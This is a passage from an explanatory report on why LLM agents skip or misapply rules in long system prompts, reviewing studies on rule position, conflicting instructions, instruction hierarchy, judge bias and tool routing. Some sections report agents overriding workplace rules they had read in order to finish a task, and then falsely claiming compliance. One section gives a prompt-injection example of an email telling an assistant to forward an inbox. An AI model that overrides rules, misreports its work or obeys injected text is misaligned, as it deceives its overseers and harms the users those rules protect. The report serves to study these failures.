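The agent's task also changed during the program. It broke the limit most in the third activity, where its script called for three concrete steps with four details each. It often asked for several of these details in one reply, which takes more than two sentences. Kutomanov describes a 2026 test by Mittal that shows that load can reduce compliance without a long session. When models had to solve a second task at the same time, compliance with format rules fell by 2–21%. It fell most for rules that applied at the end of the answer and hardly at all for prohibitions.

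The career agent reliably followed a different rule at the end of sessions. Its prompt included a scripted ending, which it carried out in 98% of sessions. This gives the shop a reason not to assume that a rule will fail just because it applies late in a session. Like the scripted ending, the identity check is a definite action at a definite moment. But the end of an activity may be a clearer signal than a refund request, and the audit didn't test an action that the agent must take before giving the user what they want.

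### Rules that oppose a model's habits

The audit found that compliance varied much more between rules than between early and late replies. The career agent had instructions not to validate everything the user said, but it praised or reassured people in 52% of its replies. It also had instructions to ask gently challenging questions, but only 1.2% of its replies challenged anything. The rate was 1.1% under an earlier prompt without that instruction. Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent followed only rules that someone could check from the text, though not all of those. For example, it often asked several questions at once when the prompt allowed only one.

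The agent's habits could also explain this pattern. Chatbots tend to agree with people, so a rule against praise has to overcome a habit learned in training. *Harness-IF*, the benchmark of rules for coding agents, measures how much this matters. It ran tasks on nine models without the rule in question, and labeled the rule as opposing the default if at least five of them behaved contrary to it. These tests gave usable evidence for 287 of the 642 rules, and *Harness-IF* relied largely on earlier human labels for the rest.

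They then tested 12 models on 60 multi-turn programming assignments, each with 25 to 35 rules. Every model scored lower on rules that opposed the defaults than on all rules together, by 3.6 to 7.4 points, with an average gap of 5.8.

This comparison understates the difference because the score for all rules includes the ones that oppose the defaults, which made up just over half of the verdicts. Removing them from the overall score roughly doubles the gap, with average compliance of about 72% for rules that oppose the defaults and 84% for the others.

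That difference is about 0.7 logits, slightly more than the value on Kutomanov's curve for the 39th place in a list. It is also about a third of the gap between the shop's tone rule and its identity check. The comparison is rough because the two groups of rules also differ in other ways.

Grading is the weakest part of *Harness-IF*. A language model took part in about 87% of the verdicts, and when the researchers used a different judge on a small sample, the two judges agreed only 62% of the time. But the main finding doesn't seem to depend on the judge, since the average gap was still 13.1 points among the rules that programs checked, although that subset had a different mix of rules.

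The benchmark also helps explain why developers mostly notice skipped rules. Rules that require an action or set a minimum accounted for 77% of the failures. Agents failed to follow these rules only slightly more often than rules that forbid or limit something (24% versus 21%), but they had over three times as many occasions to follow them. An agent with no special tendency toward omission can still produce mostly omissions, because most of its rules ask it to do something.

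Other studies also find that the content of a rule matters a great deal. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four coding agents on the policies of open-source projects. None of the agents obeyed a rule to refuse the work or to leave a step to a human, although the second kind of rule was tested in only nine or ten runs per agent. Agents complied more often with rules that added a step, but the rates varied. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out a required verification in 42% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 54%. A rule to stop or hand over conflicts with an agent's usual tendency to finish the task, and the shop's routing rule requires something similar.

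*The Compliance Gap* (2026) compared the effects of an instruction's content and its placement. It put the same instructions in the system prompt, the user's message or a tool's description, or repeated them. Compliance ranged from 26% in the tool description to 65% with repetition, but the content of the instruction explained four times as much of the variation as placement did. Placement here means which part of the input carries the instruction, not whether the instruction comes early or late in a list.

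*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked coding agents' contributions to real projects against the projects' configuration files, and found that agents tend to follow a given instruction either consistently or almost never. If the main problem were that instructions lose influence as a session goes on, agents should follow more of them early in a session and miss them later. This pattern fits better with lasting differences between rules or between agents.

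An agent's habits can easily produce what looks like a position effect. Developers rarely need to add a rule for something the agent already does. When the shop's agent pays refunds without checking identities, for example, the developer adds rule 39 at the bottom of the prompt to stop it. The newest rules therefore contradict the agent's habits more often than the original rules do, and they would fail more often wherever they were placed.

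Models' habits also affect which rules seem to fade. Canaverde and colleagues discarded constraints that models usually satisfied without being asked, and no model in McMillan's trials wrote the required comment unless the file included the instruction. In both studies, then, the failure was visible when a rule lost its influence. If the shop's rule 1 requires a friendly tone, the agent will probably stay friendly even after the rule stops having any effect. Late in a session, the agent would seem to the developer to follow rule 1 but skip the identity check, although both rules might have faded equally.

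## Which of two conflicting instructions wins

A late rule can also fail because it contradicts an earlier one. Suppose rule 6 of a prompt is to handle refunds in as few steps as possible, and the developer later adds the identity check as rule 39. The developer means rule 39 to take precedence for refunds, as a later and more specific clause often does in a contract, but the model may not give it precedence.

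The agent could obey both rules by taking rule 6 to mean "use as few steps as the other rules allow." It could also treat the two rules as conflicting and follow only one. If it drops rule 39, the developer sees the same result as if it had overlooked the rule.

### Two lines in one message

*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tests what decides such conflicts with a benchmark of 1,080 scenarios. Each scenario has a task and up to five short instructions that cannot all be followed in one reply. In one, the model has to write out account data, and the instructions require different capitalization for the field names. Other scenarios concern which tool to call first, where to write a file, the order of three steps, or whether to carry out an action. Programs, rather than a language model, identified the model's choice from its text or tool calls.

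The researchers kept the text of each instruction fixed and varied its position, the role of the message that carried it (such as system or user), and the label above it, such as "Operator policy for this deployment". They tested 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Twelve were from Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, and the other two were the two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss. Each Qwen model ran both with and without "thinking", a stretch of reasoning before the answer, while gpt-oss always reasons. These 26 set-ups produced 1,887,356 scored replies. Unless noted otherwise, the percentages below cover only decided replies, where the model acted on one of the competing instructions.

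One test set a user's instruction against a note saved from an earlier session. The researchers put both lines either in the same message as the task or in separate user messages before it. The first line won 72% to 95% of the time in the single message and 23% to 63% in separate messages. The lines were in the same order in both versions, at almost the same distance from the reply. The main change was the markers between messages, so the number of tokens before or after a line can't explain the difference.

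A second test is closer to the shop's problem because both lines were in the system message, one labeled as operator policy and the other as repository configuration. Each line came first in half the trials. Whichever line came second won only 11% to 36% of the time, and less than half the time in every set-up.

The table shows how often the earlier of two conflicting lines won. The ranges cover the different models and thinking modes in each family.

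| Location of the two lines | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in one user message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| In separate user messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| Both in the system message | 64–76% | 77–89% | 67–71% |
| First in the system message, second in a later message | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |

Order seems to matter much more when two rules conflict than when a model can follow both, though the models and tasks compared here differ. In the set-up with the weakest order preference, moving a line from first to second place in the system message lowered its average success from 64% to 36%, a loss of 1.1 logits. In the set-up with the strongest order preference, success fell from 89% to 11%, a loss of 4.2 logits. On Kutomanov's curve for word swaps that don't conflict, the 39th rule loses only about 0.6 logits.

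Position therefore helps determine which of two conflicting rules the model skips. If the shop's developer swapped rules 6 and 39, the agent might start checking identities, even though position has little effect on the other thirty-eight rules. The developer can test for a conflict by deleting rule 6 and leaving rule 39 where it is. If the agent then checks identities reliably, rule 39's late position wasn't enough on its own to cause the failure.

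The conflicting lines in these tests were adjacent or nearly adjacent, but two rules in a long prompt can be thousands of tokens apart. The experiment doesn't measure whether the first line keeps its advantage over that distance. Also, neither line was worded as an exception to the other, so the results may understate how well a carefully written exception would work.

Reasoning before the answer somewhat reduces the first line's advantage. With thinking on, the first line in a single user message won less often at 10 of the 12 Qwen sizes, and the drop in Qwen 3 was 4 to 13 percentage points. The first line still won at least 72% of the time in every set-up with thinking.

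### When a later message disagrees

A customer's message might also conflict with the instruction to check identity, as in "Please just refund me now, I don't have time for checks." When an instruction in the system message conflicted with one in a later user message, tool result or saved note, the Qwen models usually followed the later one, while gpt-oss usually followed the system message.

Size alone doesn't explain the difference. The gpt-oss-120b model followed the system-level line in 76% of decided replies, while Qwen3.5-122B, which is about as large, did so in 35% to 37%. But gpt-oss often took no action, usually because it asked for missing information. When Laddha and colleagues counted every usable reply, the figure was 51% for gpt-oss-120b and 30% to 31% for Qwen3.5-122B. By that count, the smaller gpt-oss model dropped to 35%, about the same as the best Qwen model.

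An earlier line in the system prompt can thus override a late one, because the first of two conflicting lines in a message tends to win. A later message can also override it, because in Qwen the newer message tends to win. Moving the identity check to the top of the system prompt could help against rule 6, but the customer's messages would still come later and could override it.

Qwen models also tend to follow the newer message when neither instruction is in the system prompt. When two conflicting instructions came from the user, a tool or a saved note, the later one won 69% to 89% of the time in Qwen 3, 60% to 81% in Qwen 3.5 and 51% to 58% in gpt-oss. The effect was strongest when the later instruction came after the task. In Qwen 3, the later instruction won 17 to 29 percentage points less often when both came before the task. The researchers suggest that a model may read a line after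 the task as a correction to it. For example, a customer might request a refund and then, in another message, ask the agent to skip the check.

The message's role also mattered, though not always as expected. For tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the researchers compared a policy placed first in the system message with the same labeled text in a user message. In all 26 set-ups, the policy won less often in the system message, by 6 to 49 points. This doesn't prove that the system role itself weakens a policy, because the two versions also placed the policy differently relative to the tool definitions. The software that assembles the model's input puts those definitions in the system part (the developer part for gpt-oss). In tasks about output format, which offered no task tools, no set-up showed a clear drop.

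Surrounding text can also weaken the policy. In 50 tool and file-writing scenarios, the researchers compared bare instructions with the same instructions embedded in realistic text, including an operator prompt of about 200 words. The system-level policy's success rate fell from 76% to 46% in the smaller gpt-oss model and from 85% to 70% in the larger one. In Qwen, the change went in both directions. The competing instructions also had text around them, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the operator prompt's length. That prompt was also far shorter than the shop's 12,000 tokens.

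Models rarely mention these conflicts. When the conflicting instructions came from different sources, at most 2.9% of decided replies in any set-up flagged the conflict or hedged about it. A developer reading the shop's records would therefore usually find no sign that the agent had weighed the identity check against another instruction.

### What the instruction hierarchy settles

Some models are trained specifically to handle conflicts between messages. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposed that models should rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool results. The main concern was security. For instance, an email assistant might read a message instructing it to forward the user's entire inbox to a stranger. If the model gives that text the same authority as its developer's instructions, it may obey.

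The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo with two kinds of examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, put the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse when it couldn't otherwise proceed. Resistance to attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%, but the model also sometimes refused harmless requests.

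OpenAI has since added a level for developers. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives the order of priority as system messages from the model's provider, then developer messages, user messages and tool results. The shop's system prompt would be a developer message in this scheme, as were the operator instructions given to gpt-oss in the conflict tests.

Guo and colleagues state the policy as a rule about sets. Let B₀ be all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that the instructions of the i-th role allow, counting from the highest. The model keeps a running set of acceptable responses:

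Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

The model follows a lower role's instructions when they are compatible with all instructions from higher roles, and otherwise ignores them. For example, if a customer asks to skip the identity check that rule 39 requires, the model follows rule 39.

The formula doesn't cover contradictions between two rules in the same message. If rule 6 and rule 39 were incompatible, no response would satisfy the whole system prompt, so its set would be empty. Taken literally, the formula would then discard all forty rules, including the ones on tone and routing, which its designers surely don't intend. The policy ranks roles on the assumption that each role's instructions are consistent.

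The training data also doesn't teach a model which of two contradictory lines in one system prompt to follow. Guo and colleagues put deliberately conflicting instructions only in lower-priority messages so that programs could grade the responses. Training GPT-5-Mini on this data raised its average score on 16 robustness tests from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its score on conflicts between system and user messages from 84% to 95%.

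Gpt-oss shows the same difference between conflicts this training covers and conflicts it doesn't. OpenAI trained it to rank developer messages above user messages, and in decided replies it usually follows the developer's instruction over a conflicting one in a later message. But when two instructions within the developer message conflict, it follows the second only 29% to 33% of the time. The hierarchy training plausibly explains why gpt-oss does better than Qwen when the conflict is between messages, although the two families also differ in other training, message format and the software that ran them.

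### An appended exception

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a case that closely resembles the shop's problem. Wahi ran systems in which language models repeatedly tested and rewrote the prompts of working agents, most of which reviewed contracts and legal compliance. One agent's prompt had a section that opened with an emphatic instruction to read a reference file before doing anything else. In tests without file access, the agent kept trying to obey, and four cases timed out.

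The model that rewrote the prompts added an exception to the end of the section, telling the agent not to use file tools when they were unavailable. This fixed two of the four cases. All four passed with a second version, which put the exception at the top of the section and stated that it applied "regardless of any preceding instruction requiring file retrieval".

Wahi concludes that position can matter about as much as content, but the second version changed both position and wording. Besides a claim of priority, the new version also had instructions not to retry and to analyze the text the agent already had. Separating the effects would require testing both the plain and the stronger exception at both the top and the bottom of the prompt, and the case covers only two of those four combinations.

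The numbers are also very small. If the two versions were equally good, both remaining failures would fall in the first version by chance about one time in five. Wahi ran each test only once and notes that repeating an unchanged set of tests typically changed the result by at most one case.

According to Wahi, the agent read the mandatory instruction first, began the tool call and never reached the exception. That can't be literally true, because a transformer processes the entire prompt before writing its first token. The exception may have had too little influence on the agent's choice to call the tool, or the agent may have taken the mandatory instruction to be the stronger of the two.

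A test of explicit priority in the benchmark by Laddha and colleagues suggests that the wording could have contributed to the fix. The system message stated that the lower priority number wins. Two conflicting instructions, each with a priority number from 1 to 6, followed in separate user messages. The winning number appeared first and second equally often, so a model that always followed the instruction in the same position would score about 50%.

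The smallest Qwen models did little better than that. With thinking on, the Qwen 3.5 models with at least nine billion parameters followed the stated priority in 91% to 99% of decided replies, and gpt-oss did so in 92% to 94%. Evidently, a clear statement of priority can outweigh the order of the instructions for a capable model.

Stating priority still isn't reliable enough for a rule like the identity check. When the researchers also counted usable replies that followed neither instruction, the best result fell from 99% to 87%, and no model reached 95%. Numbered tags in separate messages also state priority more clearly than a sentence inside a long prompt, so the test only indirectly supports rewording an exception.

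### More conflicts and separate files

Long prompts can contain several contradictions at once. Laddha and colleagues tested this in a smaller experiment called Load, which put 2, 4, 8 or 12 instructions in the system message, with up to six groups of conflicting lines. They used harmless filler instructions to keep the list the same length when the number of conflicts changed. For conflicts about tool calls and file writing, they measured how often the model acted on any of the competing options.

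The table gives the change in that share, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Change | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one conflict to three, among eight instructions | −4.0 (−12.8 to 5.0) | −1.0 (−6.9 to 4.7) | −8.8 (−18.3 to 0.6) |
| From two instructions to twelve, with one conflict | +9.6 (−0.4 to 20.6) | −17.6 (−29.2 to −7.1) | +1.4 (−15.0 to 15.5) |

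Only the drop for Qwen 3.5 in the second row is clearly different from zero, and having more instructions probably doesn't explain it. When the twelve instructions contained six conflicts instead of one, the same models acted on one of the options 11.8 points more often. The low score seems specific to one arrangement of twelve lines.

The experiment had only ten sets of instructions, so it could easily miss moderate effects. It is also a weak test of whether longer lists reduce compliance, because twelve lines is short and the model got credit for following either side of a conflict. Because of that scoring, the results also don't show whether the first of two conflicting lines keeps its advantage when other rules surround it.

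In McMillan's experiment with coding agents, compliance was about the same without a contradicting instruction (63.7%) as with one (64.1%), possibly because in many sessions the agent never saw the contradiction. The contradicting line was in a second file, AGENTS.md, alongside the main CLAUDE.md file. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code doesn't load AGENTS.md by default when it finds a CLAUDE.md file. The handbook is newer than the experiment, so the version McMillan used may have behaved differently. If it had the same default, the agent would have seen the contradiction only when it opened AGENTS.md itself.

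## Rating protocols, mandatory tool calls and routing rules

The shop's last three rules each require an action at a particular moment. The agent has to notice that the moment has come, apply the rule, and act in time, before it closes the case, pays the refund or answers the billing question. The customer usually can't tell whether it did. The developer can check the log, a record that the software around the agent keeps of its messages and tool calls. In this constructed example, the log would show the following:

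| | Rating protocol (rule 38) | Identity check (rule 39) | Routing (rule 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the rule applies | The agent has finished a case | The agent is about to pay a refund | The customer asks about billing |
| Rule followed | A score for every criterion, then the case closes | A successful check, then the refund | A handover to the billing agent, with no answer first |
| Rule skipped | The case closes without scores | A refund with no check before it | The agent answers the question itself |
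| Rule followed badly | Scores for only some criteria | A check after the refund, or a refund after a failed check | A handover to the wrong agent, or only after an answer |

A log shows which action is missing but seldom shows why. If a refund has no check before it, the agent may not have recognized the customer's message as a refund request, rule 39 may have had too little influence, or the agent may have considered the rule and gone ahead anyway. Placing the rule late in the prompt could weaken its influence, but is less likely to make the agent misread the customer's message.

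### Recognizing when a rule applies

Rating protocols, mandatory tool calls and routing rules are all conditional rules, and models from 2024 and early 2025 were poor at following them. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) collected the system prompts of 50 agents, including the coding tool Cursor, mostly from open repositories. It combined these prompts with user requests to make 707 test inputs, which averaged 1,723 words and 11.9 rules. Programs, GPT-4o or both checked each answer, and a conditional rule counted toward the score only when its condition was met.

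| Model | Plain rules | Conditional rules | Rules about tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.8% | 37.5% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 35.1% | 43.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.3% | 36.9% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.1% | 41.4% | 44.4% |

Across all 15 models, compliance was 46–60% for plain rules, 24–42% for conditional rules and 40–46% for rules about tools. These categories overlap, since a rule about tools can also be conditional. The gap between plain and conditional rules was 0.5 to 1.1 logits, similar to or larger than the 0.6-logit drop for the 39th rule in a list on Kutomanov's curve. A developer who adds conditional rules at the bottom of a prompt could easily mistake the lower compliance with conditional rules for a position effect.

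To find out why models failed, Qi and colleagues took the conditional rules that four models had broken, removed the conditions, and tested the models again. In more than 30% of cases the model now complied, which suggests that it had failed to recognize that the condition held. In the rest it failed even without a condition to check. The 30% may be too high, because some failed rules will succeed on a second try with any rewording. The researchers report no test of rewording alone.

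They also examined 50 tool errors from each of the four models. The most common were using a forbidden tool and omitting a required one. Models that reason before answering omitted required tools more often, possibly because they relied more on existing knowledge. Such reliance would probably also lead an agent to skip the identity check, since the check contributes nothing to the answer.

Compliance fell as prompts got longer, and above 6,000 words almost no model followed every rule in a prompt. The shop's prompt has roughly 9,000 words. But the longer prompts also had different rules, and usually more of them, and the researchers didn't move any rule to a different position, so the decline is not evidence about the effect of position.

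Newer models are probably better at following conditional rules. The 12 models in the coding benchmark *Harness-IF* followed a little under 80% of its rules overall. But the two benchmarks use different rules and graders, so comparing their scores doesn't show how much models have improved on conditional rules.

### A skipped rating and a biased one

Suppose rule 38 tells the agent to score each finished case from 1 to 5 for accuracy, tone, speed and resolution, in that order. If the agent closes the case without scores, it has skipped the protocol. If it records all four scores but would have scored differently with the criteria in another order, the scores are biased even though the log looks complete. The research on order in rating tasks concerns the second problem.

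Much of this research studies LLM judges, language models that grade text. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight judges on stories, news summaries and chatbot answers. They first gave each judge a five-point scale with a description of each score, and listed the scores in ten orders so that every score appeared twice in each position. A judge that ignored order would choose each position 20% of the time.

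The table gives the results for 1,600 ratings of news summaries.

| Judge | Chose the first option listed | Chose the last option listed |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

The two sizes of gpt-oss differ, and Gemma leans the opposite way from the smaller gpt-oss model. The favored end also depended on the model in the results for lists of rules.

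Xu and colleagues then had the judges score four or six criteria in one reply, as in the shop's protocol, and varied their order. A typical criterion's average score was 0.21 to 0.53 points higher in its best position than in its worst, depending on the judge and the texts. The largest shift was 0.80 points, for Qwen3.5-9B. These gaps somewhat exaggerate the effect, because chance alone would produce a difference between the best and worst positions, but 58 of 60 statistical tests showed that a criterion's position affected its score. If the shop had a person review every case that scored below 4 for tone, a shift of half a point could change which cases got a review.

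The order of the score options also affected which answer a judge preferred. When the researchers averaged scores over ten orders instead of using one fixed order, the top choice among four candidate answers changed on 15–41% of prompts. The larger gpt-oss model barely favored any position in the list, yet its top choice still changed on 21–38% of prompts. Many of these changes therefore seem to come from unstable scores for individual answers rather than from a steady preference for one end of the list.

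Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options made almost no difference. Adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third. This is modest evidence that examples would improve the shop's protocol. Models in *AGENTIF* also followed rules given through examples more often than plain ones. Averaging over several orders helped most, and three orders gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with human raters that ten gave.

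*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) lists other biases from earlier studies that can affect an agent rating its own cases, including a tendency for judges to favor their own output and effects from the labels attached to scores. None of these depends on where the protocol is in the system prompt. Moving rule 38 to the top would leave its four criteria in the same order, so there is no obvious reason to expect the move to remove a bias caused by that order.

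Skipping is harder to assess because the judges had no other task and were asked directly for scores. The shop's agent has to remember the rating after giving the customer what they wanted, with nothing in the conversation to remind it. Nepal and colleagues' career agent showed that an agent can reliably do something at the end of a conversation. No study here measured how often an agent skips a rating protocol when the developer moves it within the prompt, so we don't know how much of this failure is due to position. The lack of a clear cue is at least as plausible a cause.

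The developer can find skipped ratings by counting closed cases without scores. The developer can test for biased ratings separately, by having the agent rate the same finished cases again with the criteria in another order and comparing the scores.

### A required call before an action

The identity check is a procedural rule because it specifies how the agent must reach a result that the customer could receive even if the agent skipped the check. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin used tool-call logs from 2,031 sessions to measure whether models followed such procedures. The table covers six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o.

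| Procedure | Average compliance | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Read each file individually | 0% | 0% |
| Scan for personal data, mask it, then analyze | 4% | 0–12% |
| Read three sources individually, compare them, then give a verdict | 20% | 0–100% |
| Read a file and report on it before going to the next | 63% | 0–100% |
| Record a reason for each decision | 97% | 88–100% |

Masking personal data is the closest match to the identity check. Both are protective steps that must come before the main work, and the final result can look fine without either. In the file-reading task, the models could take a shortcut by using a tool that processed many files at once. The masking task had no such tool, and the models still failed to follow the procedure in 96% of sessions.

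Shin argues that models learn this pattern in training, where people compare texts and reward the better one. Written reasons make an answer look better, while masking adds work that readers of the answer never see. This fits the results, but five tasks are limited evidence for a general explanation, and the tasks differ in other ways. For example, masking requires three steps in order, while recording a reason takes one.

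The result for file reading also depended heavily on the wording of the request. With the plainest wording, "check these files", no model read them individually. Adding a ban on reading them in batches raised compliance to between 90% and 100% in four of the six models, but only to 10% in Llama 3.3, and it stayed at 0% in GPT-4o. Mentioning a deadline raised compliance in all six, to between 30% and 100%, even though a deadline has no bearing on how files should be read.

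Another experiment removed the tool for reading files in batches. Average compliance across three models rose from 0% to 75%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini reached 100%, but Llama 3.3 reached only 24%. Part of this gain is automatic, because without the tool a model can read every file only by opening them one by one. For the shop, the equivalent shortcut is a refund tool that works whether or not the agent has checked the customer's identity. A later section covers ways to force the call in software.

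The placement experiment described earlier combined four placements with four wordings of the request across 192 sessions. Wording explained 35.8% of the variation in compliance and placement 8.9%, which is the basis for the claim that content matters four times as much as placement.

That ratio depends on which wordings the experiment included. File-reading compliance ran from 0% to 100% across the four wordings, which left less of the variation for other factors to explain. If the wordings had been more alike, placement would have looked more important. Compliance still ranged from 26% with the instruction in a tool's description to 65% with repetition, a difference of about 1.7 logits, so placement had a considerable effect. But part of that effect may come from how often the instruction appeared, and none of it concerns whether an instruction comes early or late in a list. The result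 is a reason for the shop not to rely on the refund tool's description alone to convey rule 39, but the evidence comes from models that are now more than a year old.

Developers should also check the log, which records whether the call took place, rather than ask the agent whether it followed a rule. In ten sessions with the plain wording, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure every time but never followed it. Nine people who read only the models' text failed, by majority vote, to recognize any of the 15 compliant sessions they saw. Shin adds a proof that no reader could reliably detect compliance from text alone. However, the proof assumes that the part of the behavior a reader can't predict is statistically independent of the text, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

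An agent can also make too many calls, as in Wahi's case of the unavailable file. A reader could tell the two problems apart from the log, but not from a count of failed cases.

### Rules that the agent has read

Complaints about late rules generally assume that the agent overlooked them. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2026) tested this assumption for rules in workplace documents, using 97 scenarios in which an agent could finish its assignment only by breaking a rule. In one, the agent had to release a research payment that needed two signatures and had only one. The right response was to do as much as the rule allowed, then stop and report.

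Each scenario had one version in which the rule was in an internal document that the assignment referred to, and another in which the user stated the same rule in the assignment itself. Programs checked the tools' records to see whether the agent had touched what the rule protected. The researchers also varied what they call persistence. In some runs, the agent was told to finish the task, and the software sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. The table shows how often 12 open models broke the rule.

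| | Rule in a document | Rule stated by the user |
|---|---|---|
| Without persistence | 32.2% | 4.7% |
| With persistence | 43.6% | 8.5% |

With persistence, the agents broke a rule stated in a document 1,016 times. In 98.3% of these violations, the text of the rule had appeared in a tool result before the agent first used a work tool. A language model examined a sample of 98 violations and found that in 87 the agent had written down the rule in its reasoning before acting. Agents most often gave the user's goal as their reason for overriding a rule.

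In the research payment task, for example, Gemma 4 12B found the normal route blocked and tried to sign as another person, which the tool rejected. It then stopped and reported that the payment was waiting for a signature. After the software had sent it back to work twice, it noted that an alternative payment route was only for payments the bank had returned, and used that route anyway. When the user had stated the rule in the assignment, the same model followed it through all six reminders.

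An agent can notice a rule and still fail to follow it. If the shop's log included the agent's reasoning, and it showed that the agent wrote that a refund requires an identity check, then paid the refund without one, the rule's late position would be a poor explanation because the agent clearly hadn't overlooked the rule. Moving the rule might still give it more weight against the customer's request.

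The comparison between documents and users also doesn't fit a simple recency effect. The agent reads the document after the assignment, so the document's rule is closer to the text the agent is writing, yet agents broke the rule far more often than when the user stated it. Lee and colleagues conclude that agents give more weight to rules that arrive as instructions. But the user's version also named the items the rule covered, which could also explain the difference. With the document, the agent had to work this out, for instance by connecting a requirement for two signatures with a payment record that showed one. An agent can read a rule, and even write it down, without recognizing that it applies to the case. The experiment doesn't separate this failure from the effect of authority.

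Differences between models were larger than either. With persistence, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the rules in documents and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%. Without it, six of the models broke them in at least half of the tasks, and the other six in at most 6.2%. The test did not include proprietary models such as Claude, GPT or Gemini.

The shop's situation is milder in one respect, because the identity check usually delays a refund without preventing it. It becomes comparable when the customer can't pass the check and the agent has to choose between following the rule and giving the refund. Neither column of the table applies directly, because a system prompt is neither a document the agent looks up nor a message from the user.

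Agents' own reports were again unreliable. The researchers examined 178 violations from scenarios where the agent broke the rule only with persistence. In 60 of them, the agent ended by falsely reporting that it had complied. In one case, gpt-oss-120b published a status update to thousands of subscribers and then reported that it was still a draft.

For the identity check, position is probably a minor cause. On Kutomanov's curve, it would account for a little over a quarter of the gap between rules 1 and 39, and McMillan found no clear effect in a working agent. In the experiments on procedures, some models went from never complying to always complying when the wording or the available tools changed, even though the rule stayed in the same place in the list.

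### Sending a request to the right place

Suppose a customer writes, "You took the money twice this month." Under rule 40, the agent should hand this over to the billing agent. A handover is often a tool call, or a choice from a list of agents with short descriptions. So both rule 40's position among the shop's rules and the billing agent's position in the list can matter. The research concerns the order of the list.

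When two options are nearly the same, models often take the first. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) tested how models choose between tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving models access to outside software. They used five models from 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with reasoning turned off or set to a minimum. Given two tools for placing an order that differed only in name, all five models chose the first one in 92–100% of trials, whichever tool that was.

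Other studies also found that order can strongly affect which tool a model chooses when the options are otherwise similar. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used the first of two identical tools more often. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), being first raised a tool's share of choices by 72 percentage points for two small models. But the preferred position could change even within a model. When one description praised a tool whose limit was too low for the request, one of these models strongly favored whichever tool came second.

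A difference in what the tools can do usually matters more than their order. Li and colleagues gave five models two email tools, only one of which could send a copy to another person. When the request didn't mention a copy, the models chose the first tool in 81–100% of trials. When the request asked for a copy, all five models chose the suitable tool every time, even if it came second. But when the suitable tool's address field was named "recipient_id", three of the models chose it in only 53–67% of trials, probably because the name sounds like an account number rather than an email address. A model that routes requests could pass over a billing agent with a confusing description in the same way.

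Tool order may have almost no effect when the tools are clearly different. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), small open models chose from a list of 15 tools in five different orders. The instruction-tuned models with at least four billion parameters stayed near 100% accuracy at each position and showed no consistent preference for the beginning or end of the list. The test used only two requests per tool, so it could have missed a small effect, but not one as large as the near-total preference for the first of two similar tools.

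The length of the list matters more. Gillespie and Perry (2026), in *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing*, used the catalog of a working office assistant, which had 110 agents with 584 tools between them. They measured routing with F1, a score that combines the share of the model's choices that were right with the share of the right tools that it chose. As the catalog grew from 10 agents to 110, the scores fell as follows on requests that didn't name a tool:

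| Model | 10 agents (51 tools) | 110 agents (584 tools) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58.2% | 42.1% | 16.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.3% | 45.9% | 20.4 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 63.7% | 40.6% | 23.1 points |

With the full catalog, scores on 1,435 real user requests were only 28–36%. In an older and simpler test, *HumanMCP* (2026), three small models scored about 10 points lower with 100 tools than with 10.

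Part of the decline comes from overlap between tools rather than length. A larger office catalog has more email programs and writing tools, so more than one choice can be right, and a model that picks only one gets partial credit. Even when the researchers gave the model a list of 20 tools that included every right answer, its score fell by 10 points as the full catalog grew.

They also measured the effect of tool order. A search program picked the 20 tools that best matched each request and listed the best match first. Shuffling this list lowered the score by 2.0 points on average, and by 3.8 points when the original list always had a right answer at the top. So the models favored early entries, but this effect was several times smaller than that of a growing catalog.

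The shop has far fewer destinations than the full catalog, so the kinds of errors are more informative than the scores. In the full catalog, 19% of GPT-5.4's choices were general-purpose agents when a specialist should have had the request. The shop's developer sees a similar error when the customer-service agent keeps a billing question. Both errors are understandable because a generalist can attempt almost anything. The shop's agent may also tend to finish a task instead of handing it over, as the coding agents do.

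The wording of the request also matters. Gillespie and Perry found scores above 90% at every catalog size when the request named the tool. A customer who writes "I have a billing question" gives the agent a similar cue, but one who complains that the shop took the money twice does not. If the log shows that the agent hands over the first kind of request but keeps the second, the agent is applying rule 40 and failing to recognize some of the cases the rule covers.

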